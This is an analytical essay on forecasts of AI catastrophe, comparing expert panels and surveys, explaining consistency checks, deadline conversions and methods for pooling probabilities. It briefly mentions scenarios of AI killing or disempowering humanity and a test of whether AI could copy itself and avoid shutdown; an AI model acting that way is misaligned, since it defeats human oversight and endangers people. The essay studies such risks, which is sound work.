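The ninth wave of LEAP ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Panelists estimated the probability of such a catastrophe from any cause and of one "directly caused by AI". They also gave estimates assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and assuming rapid progress, which produces AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the expert medians.

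| Catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any cause, no condition | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

The institute describes the risk from AI as roughly five times higher with rapid progress than with slow, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The risk also comes earlier with rapid progress. The medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% from now until 2050 with rapid progress, compared with about 0.02% until the end of 2030 and 0.05% for the next two decades with slow progress.

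Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

### Two comparisons that need no model

As with any cumulative probability, a later deadline can't have a lower figure. The other rule concerns the event. A narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one that contains it, because the broader event happens whenever the narrower one does. Human extinction, for instance, can't be likelier than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The two rules combine. If A can't happen without B, and deadline s is no later than deadline t, then:

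P(A by s) ≤ P(B by t)

Forecasts that break this rule are inconsistent if they come from one person, and show disagreement if they come from two people. If every member of a group follows the rule, the group's medians do too, because the median can't fall when no member's answer falls.

Evan Hubinger gives more than 10% to AI killing all humans by September 2036. If that happened, everyone alive five years before the end would have died within five years, which easily meets LEAP's definition of a catastrophe. The deadline is also earlier than 2050. Hubinger is therefore committed to a probability above 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, where LEAP's median expert gives 2%. The disagreement is real and at least fivefold, however either side spreads the risk over the years. (This takes Hubinger's post in its natural sense, as a forecast that AI will kill everyone.)

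The phrase "directly caused by AI" could account for part of the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the panel's, but not all of it. If an AI tricked two governments into a nuclear war, or designed a virus that a terrorist then released, Hubinger might say that AI had killed everyone, while a panelist might call the cause indirect and leave it out. LEAP's question about catastrophes from any cause covers both cases, along with wars and pandemics that have nothing to do with AI, yet the median expert still gives only 4.2% by 2050.

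Different expectations about progress in the next few years don't fully explain the gap between Hubinger and the panel either. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Hubinger gives a higher probability than both to a worse event with a much earlier deadline. He could still agree with the panel about what rapid progress would lead to if he expects even faster progress than the rapid scenario describes, such as superintelligence within a few years.

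Some LEAP panelists may well share Hubinger's view. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts across all questions, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### When the rules are silent

Sometimes a forecast from the same source with a different deadline makes the rule usable. Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 forecast of 10 to 20% for extinction by 2054 can't be compared directly with LEAP's figure for 2050, because the extra four years might account for the difference. But LEAP's expert median for 2100 is 5%. The event it covers includes extinction, and 2100 is well after 2054, so even the low end of Hinton's range conflicts with that median.

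Nikola Jurkovic gives about a 50% chance that humanity will be "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. This forecast is harder to compare with LEAP's figures, which are for an event in which at least a tenth of people die. People could lose all power without that many deaths. LEAP's figures also don't assume that there will be no slowdown.

The rules can reveal a disagreement but can't establish agreement. A 1% forecast from Hubinger would have been compatible with LEAP's 2%, but also with a 30% chance that AI kills half of humanity by 2050 and leaves the rest alive.

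In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 of the AI safety leaders attending answered a survey question about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The respondents had already chosen to devote their careers to this risk, and the results include only those who agreed to have their answers published, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

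The right LEAP figure to compare with the leaders' 25% is the 10% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, not the 5% for one caused by AI, because the leaders' question didn't require AI to be the cause. Disempowerment also needn't kill anyone, so a leader who gives 25% conflicts with the median LEAP expert only if more than 10 of those 25 percentage points are for outcomes in which at least a tenth of humanity dies. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which may not conflict with the median LEAP expert at all. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future without people like us if human preferences still shaped it, and another asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

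### Why the 24 Delphi probabilities can't be added

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers for a much shorter period. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and the three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030.

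In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on that scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. LEAP's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. The highest estimates were for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21%), power centralisation (18%) and competitive dynamics (16.6%). With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

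Eighteen risks of at least 10% add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. The sum counts some disasters several times. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other categories, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, describe why a disaster happens. If a company rushed out an unsafe system to beat a rival, regulators missed it and a million people died, that one disaster would count in at least three categories. The sum is the expected number of categories that will contain a catastrophe, which is less useful than a probability.

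Multiplying the chances of avoiding each risk gives the chance of avoiding them all only if the risks are independent. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10%, for example, would give a chance of at least one catastrophe of 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But Saeri and colleagues think the risks are likely to be correlated, and they never asked for the combined probability. Different people also rated different risks, from as few as 34 experts for environmental harm to as many as 163 for lack of transparency. The estimates therefore give only a lower limit for the combined probability, 21.5%, which is the probability of the most likely single risk.

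Public accounts reported this in different ways. A statement from the University of Queensland (2026) gave "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a catastrophic outcome, which is true but less than half the probability that the panel's figures support. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one in five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. That leaves out the financial and intangible thresholds. An expert could have reached 21% while thinking mainly of a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody.

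The Delphi panel's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for nearly the same deadline. LEAP's catastrophe is a much narrower event, so the gap isn't evidence of disagreement. The panel's forecast is better compared with another LEAP question, on whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by that date (62% × 25%).

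LEAP's 16% is lower than the Delphi figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, even though the LEAP question has a far lower threshold for deaths. This might be because the LEAP question leaves out a collapse of democracy or privacy that causes no deaths or financial losses. The assumptions also differ. The Delphi figure falls to 12% with practical safeguards, so LEAP's 16% lies between the two Delphi scenarios. The apparent seventyfold gap may disappear once the definitions are aligned.

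### Converting to a common deadline

Readers sometimes need an answer that the rules don't provide, so the table converts several forecasts to the ten years from September 2026 to September 2036. The conversion changes only the deadline, not each forecaster's event or conditions, so the last column doesn't rank forecasters by how worried they are.

| Forecast in its own terms | Assumption | Chance by September 2036 |
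|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10%, AI kills all humans, by September 2036 | none | more than 10% |
| Turner: one in three, AI kills humanity, by October 2036 | none | about one in three |
| Jurkovic: about 50%, humanity destroyed or disempowered, by end of 2030, no slowdown | none | at least about 50% |
| Hinton, 2024: 10 to 20%, extinction, by 2054 | constant yearly risk | 3.5 to 7% |
| LEAP experts: 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, AI catastrophe | constant yearly risk from 2031 to 2050 | 0.8% |
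| AIRO: 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, AI catastrophe | constant yearly risk from 2031 to 2050 | 2.1% |
| Safety leaders: 25%, extinction or disempowerment, before 2100 | constant yearly risk | 4% |
| Safety leaders, same forecast | all the danger comes when AGI arrives | at least 12.5% |
| Delphi panel: 21.5%, catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, by September 2030 | constant yearly risk, continuing after 2030 | 38% |

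The LEAP conversion is fairly safe because it estimates the probability for a date between two that the experts forecast. Under any model, the answer must lie between 0.3% and 2%. The Delphi conversion is the weakest in the table because it extends a five-year forecast six years past the last date the experts considered. Without a model, we can infer from their forecast only that the chance by 2036 is at least as high as the chance by 2030.

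The two rows for the safety leaders show how much the assumption can matter. Their survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. If AGI is certain to arrive before 2100 and all the danger comes on arrival, half of the 25% risk, or 12.5%, falls by 2033. If the yearly risk is constant, only about 3% falls by then. The leaders therefore look less worried than Hubinger about the next decade if the risk is constant, and at least as worried if it all comes when AGI arrives. A writer who has only these figures should report that the comparison depends on which assumption is used.

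The second assumption is closer to how people in this field usually describe the danger, but it is still rough. The median risk and the median date may come from different respondents. Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended, weakly, to give a higher risk, so more than half of the group's risk may fall in the early years.

A constant yearly risk suits some events better than others. For LEAP's smaller harm event, it converts 62% by 2050 to about 20% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. The experts' answers on timing imply similar figures, about 16% and 31%. A constant risk makes sense here because the event could come from an error in a power grid or from a cyberattack, and neither requires a new technology.

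The assumption of constant risk fits Hinton's forecasts less well. It converts his 2024 forecast to between 3.5% and 7% for the next ten years, but in September 2026 he largely agreed with an estimate of more than 10%. He may have changed his mind since 2024 or never have thought the risk was constant. Either way, the converted range shouldn't appear under his name as a ten-year forecast.

### Sceptics who agree about the next thousand years

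The choice of deadline can also determine whether two groups seem to disagree. For example, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, covers a 2023 adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical participants. It gives each group's median answers to questions about different periods.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
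| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Each group had eleven members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at the project's funder and by other people in effective altruism. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The thousand-year question covered extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average well-being below 4 out of 10.

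The gap between the groups shrinks from a factor of about 170 to 1.3, partly because of timing. Both groups expect powerful AI this century, but the sceptics expect it to displace humans as the main force shaping the future roughly four centuries later than the concerned group does. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group puts most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

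The longer horizon can't explain the whole difference, because the last question also covers a broader event. If the sceptics' 30% built up at a constant rate, the probability of that event before 2100 would be about 2.7%, still more than twenty times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. The rest of the difference must come from a slow start to the danger, outcomes that leave people alive, or both. Someone might easily think that AI is likely to make people miserable but very unlikely to kill them all.

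If 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe, the concerned group's medians imply that it would give a (40 − 20)/80, or 25%, chance of one of the very bad outcomes still happening. The sceptics' medians imply almost exactly 30%. This calculation treats each group's medians as one person's beliefs and assumes that any existential catastrophe would count among the very bad outcomes. Even so, it suggests that the sceptics don't regard AI as harmless in the long run, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

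The two groups may also agree less than they appear to. Participants in both stressed that they weren't confident about distant events, and a forecast of 30% or 40% over a thousand years could partly reflect that uncertainty. The groups still disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to do so, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

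Evidence from the next few years is unlikely to settle much of this disagreement. The groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty.

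## Combining several forecasts

Someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety may have several forecasts and want one number. Suppose three more invented forecasters, Anna, Ben and Carla, put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2056 at 1%, 10% and 50%. They mean the same event and assume no special conditions, so their forecasts can be combined. There are three usual ways to do this.

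- The linear pool is the ordinary average: (1% + 10% + 50%)/3, or 20.3%.
- The median is the middle answer, 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by converting the answers to odds of 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1. Multiplying these as fractions gives 1/891, and the cube root of that is about 1/9.6. Odds of 1 to 9.6 are a probability of 9.4%. (Forecasters often call this "averaging the log odds", which is the same calculation.)

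A precaution that is worth taking only above 15% passes with the linear pool and fails with the other two methods.

### What each method assumes

The linear pool is right if one of the three forecasters has analysed the risk correctly, the other two add no information, and you have no idea which one is correct. Each of 1%, 10% and 50% then has a one in three chance of being the right figure, so your own credence should be their average, 20.3%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool with this argument.

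The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have all looked at roughly the same evidence and misjudged it at random. If people are as likely to double the odds by mistake as to halve them, the errors tend to cancel in the geometric mean. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. It would be 10% whether Carla said 11% or 99%, so it suits a survey in which some people misread the question or didn't take it seriously.

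Supporters of the geometric mean like that it gives the same result whether you pool the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an AI system fails a safety test, and all three forecasters consider the failure twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, so each forecaster's odds double. The geometric mean then gives 17.2% in either order, while the linear pool gives 33.8% if you pool first and 28.9% if the forecasters update first.

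Defenders of the linear pool reply that the failed test is also evidence about which forecaster is right. Carla expected the failure more than Anna did, so Carla should now get more weight. If you adjust the weights in proportion to the probability each forecaster gave to the failure, the linear pool gives 33.8% in either order. The discrepancy came from keeping the weights equal after the test failed.

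The geometric mean of odds also has a fault that matters for forecasts covering several periods, which is that the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. These could be a catastrophe before 2050, a later catastrophe, and no catastrophe. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. Medians give only 25% each. Averages give one third each, which is the only sensible answer. Rescaling the geometric means to add up to 100% would make the pooled risk before 2050 depend on whether anybody had also asked about later years.

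### An answer of zero

The methods differ most when someone gives a tiny probability. The table keeps Ben at 10% and Carla at 50% and lowers Anna's answer.

| Anna's answer | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |
| one in a million | 20.0% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 20.0% | 10% | 0 |

With the geometric mean, a single forecast of zero makes the result zero, however many other forecasters disagree. Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but as the table shows, the number they pick can change the result tenfold.

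The linear pool has the opposite weakness, since one high answer can dominate it. A reader's comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Someone replied that you shouldn't simply average if you already know that a few people are completely wrong. That advice is hard to apply to AI risk, because people disagree about which forecasters those are.

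### Extremizing

None of the three methods takes account of how much evidence the forecasters share. When two experts both say 25%, the right combined forecast can be 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on where they started and how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose both started at 50% and found separate pieces of evidence. Each piece cut the odds to a third of what they were, so both together should cut them to a ninth, which gives 10%. If both had instead started at 10%, each piece would have tripled the odds, and together they would justify 50%. If both experts had relied on the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 25%.

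Extremizing is an attempt to correct for evidence that the forecasters don't share. It moves the pooled forecast further from a starting point, usually 50%. On the log-odds scale, with m for the average, b for the starting point and d for the strength of the correction:

extremized log odds = b + d × (m − b)

With d at 1.5, the geometric mean for Anna, Ben and Carla falls from 9.4% to 3.2% if the starting point is 50%, but rises to 25% if the starting point is 1%. Nobody knows the proper starting point for an AI catastrophe, and many people would say it is well below 50%.

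### What the tournaments found

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their method, an extremized geometric mean of odds, beat several widely used alternatives.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, studied why pooling helps, using four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters. For untrained people working alone, averaging cancelled random error, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07. About 0.02 of that gain was lost, mostly because averages end up too close to 50%. This happens because probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, so errors near either end can be much larger towards the middle than away from it. Averaging on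 an unbounded scale similar to log odds almost removed this bias. A more elaborate method that also extremizes did best overall, but it fell behind when nearly all the forecasters came from the same team, because they had already shared what they knew and their remaining disagreements were mostly noise.

Jaime Sevilla compared methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Lower Brier scores are better.

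| Method | Recent forecasts weighted more | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| The same, extremized | 0.111 | 0.126 |

The geometric mean beats the linear pool, but giving recent forecasts more weight helps every method more than switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean does. Sevilla chose the strength of the extremizing after seeing the outcomes, so the results overstate its benefit. Another analyst pointed out that Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident and have since improved, so extremizing that worked on old questions may be too strong for new ones.

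Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied what a pooling method can guarantee when the person using it doesn't know how the experts' evidence overlaps. Without further assumptions, it can guarantee nothing. For example, if two experts each see one of two tossed coins and are asked whether the coins match, both will say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from their forecasts.

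Combining forecasts can guarantee a minimum improvement over the starting point if each extra expert's evidence adds less than the last one's, in a sense that the paper makes precise. Neyman and Roughgarden express this guarantee as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence could make. With two experts, choosing one at random guarantees 50%, and averaging their forecasts guarantees 71%. If the starting point is known, averaging and then extremizing guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the guarantees for the same three methods drop to 14%, 25% and 31%. The recommended strength of extremizing approaches the square root of three, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents the same results.

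This theory supports extremizing more than it supports the geometric mean. Neyman and Roughgarden average estimates of quantities such as economic growth, without converting anything to odds. Sevilla applied their formula to log odds and it worked well on Metaculus, but their proof doesn't cover that use.

### Why this may not carry over to AI catastrophe

These tests used short-term questions about ordinary events. The 2022 analysis by Satopää and colleagues used only questions open for 180 days or less, and about 36% of Sevilla's questions resolved as yes. Neither data set can show which method works for an event that has never happened and has a deadline decades away.

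The tests also barely distinguish between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, the Brier score for a forecast of 1% is only about 0.0001 worse than for 0.1%. A method could therefore get every tiny risk wrong by a factor of ten and still get the best score. Satopää and colleagues also replaced forecasts of exactly 0% with 1%, which is reasonable for elections and treaties but would remove most of the disagreement about AI extinction by 2030.

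In a geopolitical tournament, a forecaster who says 1% when others say 20% has often read news that the others missed, so it helps that the geometric mean is closer to 1% than the arithmetic mean is. People who give extreme answers about AI may just have more extreme temperaments. Extremizing is even harder to justify. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and people who forecast AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and each other's numbers.

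Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. A follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on near-term questions and their long-range forecasts of risk.

I would not extremize forecasts of AI catastrophe, and for a decision I would start from the linear pool. Expected losses are proportional to probability, and if Carla might well be right, the result shouldn't depend much on whether Anna says 0.1% or one in a million. Anyone with good reasons to reject Carla's argument should give Carla less weight, preferably before seeing how this changes the result. The median, reported with the quartiles, is better for describing a survey.

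### Convert first or pool first

Readers often need to pool forecasts and convert them to a new deadline, and the order of these steps changes the answer. Suppose Anna now gives a constant risk of 1% per decade, Carla gives a constant risk of 50% per decade, and the reader wants the risk over thirty years.

Pooling first gives an average of 25.5% per decade, which extends to 58.7% over three decades (1 − 0.745³). Extending first gives 3.0% for Anna (1 − 0.99³) and 87.5% for Carla (1 − 0.5³), which average 45.2%. The order also matters with the geometric mean of odds, but there pooling first gives the lower result, 25.0% compared with 31.6%.

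For the linear pool, extending each forecast before averaging is right. A reader who doesn't know whether Anna or Carla is correct is in the same position as Tomas, who had to extend each possible rate separately before averaging. Averaging first would assume a steady 25.5% per decade, which nobody in the example believes.

The right order depends on what the reader needs the number for:

| Purpose | Order | Result for Anna and Carla |
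|---|---|---|
| Risk by a later deadline, here 30 years | extend each forecast, then pool | 45.2% |
| Risk in the next year, to compare with a safety limit | convert each forecast to one year, then pool | 3.4% |
| Constant yearly risk that matches the pooled forecast for the decade | pool, then convert | 2.9% a year |

The last two rows show different quantities. Next year's risk is higher than the constant equivalent because the world in which Carla is right is the one most likely to end early. A writer who quotes 2.9% should call it an average over the decade.

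Pooling should generally come after calculating, for each forecaster, the quantity that the decision depends on. This also applies to expected waiting times. At a constant risk, Anna expects a catastrophe after 100 decades on average and Carla after two, so the mean wait is 51 decades. Pooling their risks first and then calculating the wait gives fewer than four decades.

Extending each forecast separately also lets you use each forecaster's view of timing. If Carla thinks all the danger comes in the first decade, Carla's thirty-year figure stays at 50%, and the pooled risk is 26.5%.

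### Pooling ranges

Now suppose the three forecasters give ranges for 2056: 1 to 5% from Anna, 10 to 20% from Ben and 5 to 50% from Carla. The envelope runs from the lowest end to the highest, 1 to 50%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives 5.3 to 25%.

If the ranges are imprecise credences, like Ruth's, the envelope is the safer choice. It keeps every probability that any of the three takes seriously, and the reader doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each person. An action that looks good at both 1% and 50% will normally look good to all of them. But one person who says "0 to 100%" makes the envelope useless. It can also include figures that nobody accepts. Without Carla, for example, it would run from 1 to 20%, which includes 7%, a figure both Anna and Ben reject.

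If the ranges are imprecise credences, the averaged ends are also the lowest and highest results you can get by picking one probability from each person's range and averaging the three. Here those results are 5.3% and 25%. This method suits a reader who is willing to give the three people equal weight but doesn't want to choose a figure within anyone's range. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, and in this case it produces a range that leaves out all of Anna's.

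Neither method works for second-order uncertainty, because both ignore how much weight each person gives to the figures in their range. Suppose all three, like Owen, find every figure in their range equally plausible. Their credences are the midpoints, 3%, 15% and 27.5%, which average 15.2%. Their uncertainty can be combined by giving each person's distribution a third of the total weight and adding the three together. The middle 80% of the combined distribution runs from 2.2% to 36.5%. The range between the averaged ends, 5.3% to 25%, contains only 48% of the distribution, so presenting it as a likely range would make the group look far more certain than it is.

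No single formula can combine ranges of different kinds. A reader can still report the envelope, as long as the text explains that it mixes one forecaster's uncertainty with the spread across another's scenarios.

### The respondent missing from the chart

Surveys often leave out ranges before anyone can pool them. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30%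 and 40%.

Bensinger plotted each person as a point, with one answer on each axis. One respondent gave ranges, 10 to 50% and 10 to 90%, so Bensinger left that person off the chart and explained why. This has little effect on the averages, since counting the second answer as 10% or as 90% would move the mean of 44 answers by less than two percentage points. But the chart doesn't show that this person's uncertainty covered most of the scale. Many others wrote that their numbers were unstable or might change with more thought, but on the chart their answers look as definite as everyone else's.

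The same chart could have shown the interval as a line or a rectangle. A survey can also ask each respondent for a best guess, a low figure and a high figure, and what the low and high figures mean. Without these answers, an analyst can see how much respondents disagree but not how unsure each of them is, and may be tempted to treat the disagreement as a measure of that uncertainty.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

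That substitution is central to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Froolow whose headline risk estimate is 1.6%. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe, assuming that artificial general intelligence gets built. The steps included whether safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a misbehaving system could disempower humanity. Multiplying the typical answers gives 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the typical answer was 23.2%.

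Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Because one low answer makes the product small, about half the simulations came out below 3%. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens, but its argument against using the average doesn't apply to a probability of catastrophe. If a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none. The average is misleading because the question is whether there are any civilisations, not how many to expect. But if a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, your credence in a catastrophe should be the average, 18%.

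About 5% of the essay's simulations had a risk of 50% or more. If those simulations are real possibilities with those chances, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.7%, and several critics argued that this should have been the headline figure.

Mixing different people's answers is a more serious fault, and it affects the 9.7% too. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers adds two imaginary people at 9% and lowers the average to 25%. This method assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Froolow acknowledged that it is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. It is better to multiply each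 person's answers first and then pool the totals.

The headline figure of 1.6% also depends on a few low answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion. Almost every participant had put the overall risk above 1.6%, so the figure is a poor summary of what they believed.

Froolow's main point was about the spread, and part of it still holds. A homeowner who learns that the wiring is either very safe or very dangerous should find out which electrician did it, instead of preparing for the average risk. But we can't tell from the survey whether AI risk is like this. One person may answer 50% because they think the risk would stay at 50% whatever we learned, and another because they think the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. Only the second person has a reason to investigate which it is.

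### Disagreement too wide to average

In the XPT, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave probabilities between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 general experts on existential risk gave closer answers, but these still differed by a factor of ten or more.

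The spread is wider for earlier deadlines. For 2030, the AI experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. The AI experts' median was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030, so the gap between the groups is also wider for the earlier date. Comparing only the forecasts for 2100 therefore understates how much people disagree about the next few years.

When answers are this far apart, the mean depends mostly on the few highest ones. In a group of a hundred, one person who answers 50% adds half a percentage point to the mean, which is more than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The geometric mean has the reverse problem of being too sensitive to the lowest answers. It changes depending on whether the most sceptical people wrote one in a million or one in a trillion, and probably few of them had a reason to choose one over the other.

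A forum writer who wanted one dependable number for existential risk complained that the published aggregates differ by more than a factor of ten. One Metaculus question put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, while a series of others implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of humanity would die by then. Some of that gap is justified, because the second event includes the first and also covers outcomes with survivors. But another Metaculus method of pooling the forecasts in that series gave 3.7%, so the choice of formula alone made a threefold difference. Forecasters also have little reason to try hard on these questions, because nobody would be alive after extinction to receive a good score.

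### When not to pool

Some forecasts should stay separate:

- Forecasts of different events, or with different conditions. Hinton's undefined "doom" and Jurkovic's forecast without a slowdown don't have a meaningful average.
- Repetitions of one estimate. Hubinger's "more than 10%" counts once, however many people call it reasonable.
- Figures for different policies, such as 10% with a treaty and 20% without one, when the reader is the one deciding whether to sign it.
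- Answers from two opposed camps. The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave medians of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The linear pool is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, and neither is close to what either group believes.

When forecasters fall into two camps, checking whether the decision changes between their figures is more useful than averaging them. If a precaution is worth taking even at 0.1%, there is no need to pool the forecasts. If it is worth taking only above 5%, the choice depends on which camp has the better argument, and an average would hide that.

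Forecasts of the same event over the same period can still be an unrepresentative sample. Hubinger put the probability that AI kills everyone within about ten years at more than 10%, and Turner put it at one in three, so their linear pool is more than about 22%. Both forecasts became news because they were alarming, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand rarely makes headlines. It would therefore be false to say that experts put the risk above 22%.

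## Reporting a dated range so that readers take it as meant

The last step is to report the forecast to other people. Psychologists have tested how readers understand ranges, bounds and time frames, mostly using examples about unemployment, disease and the climate. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, but they are a better guide than a writer's guess about how the public will understand "10 to 20%".

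### What readers see inside a range

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) describes three studies of how people picture the values inside a range. Participants could say that all the values were equally likely, that the middle was more likely or that the ends were more likely. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that most people chose one of the first two answers, in fairly even numbers. Between 8 and 12% chose the ends, depending on the risk. People gave similar answers for ranges of probabilities and ranges of temperatures.

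Participants who were good with numbers more often took the middle of the range to be most likely. But in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate people were more prone to treat all the values as about equally likely. A writer therefore can't count on an educated audience to assume the right distribution.

For "10 to 20%", misreading the shape alone does little harm, because all three pictures average 15% if they are symmetrical. The shape matters more when the best estimate is away from the middle of the range. If a forecaster gives 1 to 20% with a best estimate of 4%, a reader who thinks all the values are equally likely will calculate an average of 10.5%.

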